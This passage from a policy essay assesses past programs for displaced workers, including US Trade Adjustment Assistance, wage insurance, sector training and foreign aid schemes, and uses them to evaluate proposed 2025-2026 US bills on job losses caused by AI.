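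Training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and the extended unemployment pay cost about $15,000 a year. Counting both and the lost earnings, Hyman estimated a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, which he considers a lower bound. His study deserves more weight than the 2012 one because it follows people for longer and depends less on finding a similar comparison group. But it mostly describes borderline cases, in which approval depended on who read the application. It also can't measure any extra layoffs by companies that knew the program would support their workers.

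In regions with high unemployment, approved workers were about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 50 points more likely to change industry. So the training may have worked partly by getting people to places that were hiring, and AI might make such places harder to find.

Results from a federal experiment on training money are less encouraging. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 job center visitors in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for training. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reports that staff help raised earnings, but adding money for training produced no further gain within 30 months. Many people in the second group found training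 elsewhere, so the experiment measured the effect of the funding more than the effect of the training.

The best results come from sector programs, which train people for particular jobs in close cooperation with employers who are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials and found that these programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent. The programs also helped people with job search and problems such as transport. However, they served low-wage workers, and staff screened applicants for ability and motivation before assigning places by lottery. The results are therefore weak evidence of how such programs would work for a displaced manager in his fifties, or for the applicants they turned away. Per Scholas in New York, one of the most successful providers, prepared people for jobs in IT support, which AI may itself take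 over.

This failure would probably recur. Few office workers need livestock or a kiosk, so for most of them the equivalent of a capital grant is an employer ready to hire them.

### Help that arrives late

Ex-combatants in Burundi's central region waited about a year for their goods. In the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose jobs to trade, workers filed 26 applications and officials approved none. The law was strict, the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly, and the White House did little about it. In 1974 Congress gave officials 60 days to decide on an application, but many workers still waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting any services. A fund for places that lost jobs to Mexico and Canada took more than three years to start lending, and received less than $45 million.

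The United States had far better records and payment systems than Burundi, so weak administration can't be the main explanation. Leibenluft blames complicated approvals and unstable political support. In the 1980s, for example, states had to apply for administrative funding every year, which kept them from hiring permanent counselors.

Unions and employers sometimes did better. In the 1960s they used collective bargaining to set up "automation funds" for workers losing their jobs to machines. At the meatpacker Armour, managers, union officials and outside experts ran the fund together. After a poor start, they learned to combine retraining with help relocating. The funds reduced the harm but didn't prevent it, and they depended on strong unions, which most office workers don't have.

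Delay would matter at least as much with AI because long unemployment lowers people's later earnings and harms their health. Leibenluft recommends starting help when a job is clearly at risk, before any layoff. This would reduce the delay, but some of the money would go to people who would have kept their jobs.

### Help that fades

In Burundi the village boom ended when the cash did, and in Monrovia the gains from a $200 grant disappeared within a year. Hyman found that the gains of approved workers faded more slowly. By the tenth year they earned no more per year than the others, although they kept what they had gained earlier. The gains faded only in states where training was short, which he takes as a sign that the skills had become outdated. If AI changes jobs faster than trade did, skills from a short course could lose their value sooner.

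Unemployment pay doesn't solve this either. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article, most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, and benefits that stop when they find work can't make up for it. Wage insurance is meant to fill that gap. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or over:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

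The payments lasted up to two years and, under the 2009 rules, could total at most $10,000. Someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $44,000 job would get $8,000 a year and reach the limit after 15 months.

In NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the program by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young, since people aged 49 and 51 should otherwise be much alike. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. That advantage later disappeared, but they earned about $18,000 more in total over four years. The economists conclude that the program paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. An earlier study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, suggests that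 wage insurance may have similar long-run effects to TAA training, which costs much more.

So temporary help can leave a lasting benefit if it gets someone back to work sooner. But a 51-year-old and a 49-year-old from the same factory may apply for the same job, so some of the gain could come from insured workers taking jobs that uninsured workers would otherwise have gotten. For most of its history, the program excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000, so its results don't show how well-paid professionals would respond. And wage insurance only helps people who can find a job, which would be harder if AI had cut hiring across many occupations.

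### Proving that AI took the job

Sierra Leone's program required fighters to have a gun or a commander who would vouch for them, which kept out people with neither. But officials can at least check someone's military service. Whether AI took a job depends on what the employer would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. The firm may have cut jobs because it lost customers to a competitor that used AI, or it may have planned the cuts before it bought AI software.

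Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had an easier version of this problem because customs officers count imports. Even so, the approval rate for claims fell from 81 percent in 1980 to under 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Hyman's study was possible only because investigators decided similar cases differently. Leibenluft thinks officials tried too hard to keep the wrong people out. Imports from China eliminated up to 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

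Employers who are asked why they cut a job may not answer accurately. A sympathetic employer will be inclined to name AI if that gets the worker more help, while employers will tend to give another reason if naming AI brings bad publicity or a tax. The Century Foundation, another think tank, has proposed relying partly on an official list of affected occupations. That would be quicker, but the list would leave out some people displaced by AI and include others who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons.

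The simplest solution is to help all displaced workers. President Nixon made a similar proposal in 1973, when he sought to replace Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with better unemployment benefits for everyone. This would cost much more, because American employers lay off or dismiss more than a million and a half people in an ordinary month, and most of them find work without special help. A second round of help like Rwanda's, for people still out of work after, say, six months, could reduce the cost. Payroll records show how long someone has been out of work much more reliably than they could show why.

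### Schools that live on public money

Some of Sierra Leone's training providers were new organizations with little experience, and the GI Bill kept many low-quality trade schools in business. Leibenluft cites the long record of bad results at weakly regulated for-profit schools as a reason not to rely on large training vouchers.

AI could make this worse. A sudden rise in public funding would attract new schools before anyone knew which courses in "AI skills" led to jobs. An unemployed accountant can't easily judge a course in a field that barely existed two years earlier, and a school's job placement rate may not help much. Suppose 80 percent of one school's graduates find work and 60 percent of another's do. If the first school's students had an 80 percent chance of finding work without the course and the second's had a 45 percent chance, the first school added nothing and the second added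 15 percentage points. A government that pays for placements would still pay the first school more per student.

Screening is part of what makes sector programs work, so banning it could do harm. A better rule would use payroll records to compare each school's graduates with similar unemployed people. This wouldn't remove selection entirely, but it would expose schools that merely pick strong applicants.

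### People who get nothing

In Aceh, grants to civilians may have made villagers less willing to accept ex-combatants. American evidence suggests that refusing help to people who expected it can also provoke a political backlash. Leibenluft describes Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had refused more TAA applications. In a study covering 25 years, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA applications were less likely to ask for tariffs, but refusals had no such effect.

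Places with many refusals may differ in other ways, such as having weaker claims because their factories were already failing. Hyman's method could help, since an investigator's strictness is unrelated to a county's politics.

Resentment would probably recur if support went only to people displaced by AI. An analyst who lost a well-paid job to software would get retraining and extra income, while a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt would get ordinary unemployment pay. Leibenluft calls this perverse. The resentment is more likely to affect elections and support for the program than how neighbors treat each other.

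### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress introduced many bills on AI and jobs during 2025 and 2026, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Introduced | Failure it addresses | Failure it could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Lack of data on who needs help | No new benefit for workers, and employers judge the cause |
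| Tax credit for AI training | February 2026 | Training with no employer involved | Leaves out people who have already lost their jobs |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | July 2026 | Proof of cause, poor schools | Unstable funding, weak links to jobs |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | August 2026 | Training with no job at the end | Slow start, jobs that may not suit the people displaced |
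| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Support that ends too soon | Longest benefits only in a deep slump |

The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is the proposal closest to a new TAA. It would pay for individual training accounts, partnerships between employers and colleges, and grants to companies that keep or retrain staff. It avoids TAA's mistakes on eligibility, because workers would not have to show that AI was the main cause of their job loss. Officials would instead set priorities using unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends, and the priority groups would include new graduates facing a weak job market.

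The bill's rules on training are weaker. Schools would have to meet standards for completion, employment and earnings, but officials wouldn't have to compare graduates with similar people who didn't attend. Programs backed by employer commitments would get priority, but a promise to interview graduates would count, as would other features such as union involvement, so priority wouldn't guarantee graduates a job.

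For some courses leading to a degree or certificate, students would pay a third of the cost when they enroll and another third if they drop out. Each payment would be $3,000 on a $9,000 course. This should discourage people from enrolling without much thought, as the 1952 GI Bill did by making veterans pay fees out of their allowance. But many unemployed people don't have $3,000 to spare, and as written the rule would also charge someone who left because he had found a job. The school would still get its money when a student dropped out, though it often has more control than the student over whether a course is worth finishing.

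The money would come from ending bonus depreciation for AI data centers. This tax break lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year of purchase. Without it, companies would normally spread the deduction for computers over six tax years, so they would pay more tax at first and less later. The table assumes that data center owners buy $100 billion of computers every year and have enough profit to use the deductions.

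| Year | Deducted now | Deducted under the bill | Extra tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20.0 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $52.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $71.2 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 4 | $100 billion | $82.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | $94.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The fund's income would fall almost to zero by the fifth year, but if spending on equipment grew by 30 percent a year, it would stay at around the first-year level or a little higher. The fund would therefore depend on a continuing data center boom, whatever happened to unemployment. Congress would also have to approve the spending, and the program would end after five years. Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America considers the time limit a strength and calls the bill "pragmatic" in Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future*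 (2026). A time limit makes the bill easier to pass, but TAA's history suggests that states would hesitate to hire staff for a program that might soon close. PRIA, a website that tracks legislation, listed no cosponsors for the bill in August.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act with another Republican and two Democrats, and a third Republican joined later. According to PRIA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the bill would require employers to state in mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and to give a good-faith estimate of its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would publish forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. It would also study the design of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", but the bill wouldn't create one.

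The bill would authorize about $53.5 million over five years, mainly for data and forecasting. In Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*, Banks reasonably argues that the country has to understand how AI is changing work before it can give people the right skills. But layoff notices don't cover jobs that employers never advertise, and if displacement came quickly, the study might finish too late to help the first people affected.

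The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would provide jobs directly. It would tax large AI companies on either their sales or the value of the "tokens" they process (the small units of text used to price AI services), whichever raised more. The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for sales, and rise once unemployment passed 5 percent (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A new Work Protection Administration would use the money for grants to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance, and up to a fifth of the fund could go to training (PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*).

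Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who sponsors the bill, says in an interview republished in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that relying on job training during mass unemployment would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". His point holds in the previous section's model, where training can't lower unemployment if the number of jobs is fixed. Many economists object that taxing a business input is less efficient than taxing profits, because it discourages useful applications of AI along with harmful ones. Casar replies that AI sales would grow along with unemployment, while profits might have little to do with AI.

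A more serious problem is how little the tax might raise. Suppose AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year and each public job cost $75,000. A 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion and pay for 80,000 jobs, enough for a little over 1 percent of the people unemployed in November 2026. If sales were $2 trillion, the same tax would pay for 800,000 jobs. So the bill would do little in a mild downturn unless the rates rose steeply, but it could matter if AI replaced a large share of paid work. The unemployment measure that sets the rate includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none, but it would miss people who left the labor force for other reasons, as many women did in 1946.

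The jobs also wouldn't suit everyone. A laid-off programmer may not want to work in a nursery or be any good at it. Some public jobs would go to people who already worked in child care, though their old employers might then hire replacements. Paying states and charities through competitive grants also takes time, and contractors in the Liberian and Burundian programs ran late.

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would reach people faster because it would expand the existing unemployment insurance system. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, up from the current standard maximum of 26. An automatic trigger has a clear advantage over the GI Bill's allowance, which expired in 1949 just as unemployment was rising. But 8.5 percent is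 more than double the current rate, and even the worse case in the previous section's model only reached about 6.3 percent. Many people could be out of work for more than half a year without unemployment rising enough to trigger the longest benefits.

The smaller training bills would mostly help people who still have jobs. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) describes a tax credit from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, that would refund 30 percent of what companies spent on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee. Gottheimer expects it to improve workers' AI skills and productivity. It might prevent some layoffs, but companies would also claim it for courses they already planned to pay for. A bill from Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would reward hiring as well as training and support partnerships between employers and colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's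 *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). Those features make it more like the sector programs with the best results.

Grants could reach people without jobs, but the sums are small. One Democratic bill from December 2025 would authorize up to $90 million for the workers most affected by AI. The full amount would cover about 4,500 people at roughly $20,000 each, which is what two years of TAA training cost. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) proposes a more ambitious trust fund, which appears to be permanent and which AI companies would pay into. The fund could avoid the yearly uncertainty that weakened TAA if Congress didn't have to approve its spending separately.

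### Europe and Singapore

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, a European Union program much like TAA, originally helped workers whose layoffs came from changes in world trade, and later from the financial crisis. Since 2021, governments have been able to apply after almost any large restructuring, including one due to automation. The main test is now size, usually at least 200 layoffs within a few months. The fund can pay for training and job search help and give a displaced worker up to €22,000 to start a business, so it is one of the few programs for displaced workers that combine training with capital.

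The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund still has two of the old problems. An application passes through the national government, the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council, so support can come long after the layoffs. And a firm that stops recruiting, or a small one that closes, usually doesn't reach the fund's layoff threshold. In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting the fund help workers whose employers were restructuring but hadn't yet dismissed them. That would reduce some of the delay, but it wouldn't help graduates who can't find work because firms have stopped recruiting.

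Singapore has gone further in offering help regardless of what caused the job loss. Since April 2025 it has paid people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months if they look for work or take steps such as training. The payments fall from S$1,500 in the first month to S$750 in each of the last three, so people get the most money when they most need it and have a growing reason to accept a job. Citizens aged 40 or over who take certain full-time courses can get half their former pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. Most TAA trainees were also in mid-career and lost income while they studied.

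The six-month payment goes only to people who had earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less. This limit keeps costs down and directs the money to those with the smallest savings, but it would also exclude many of the accountants, analysts and programmers whose work is most exposed to AI.
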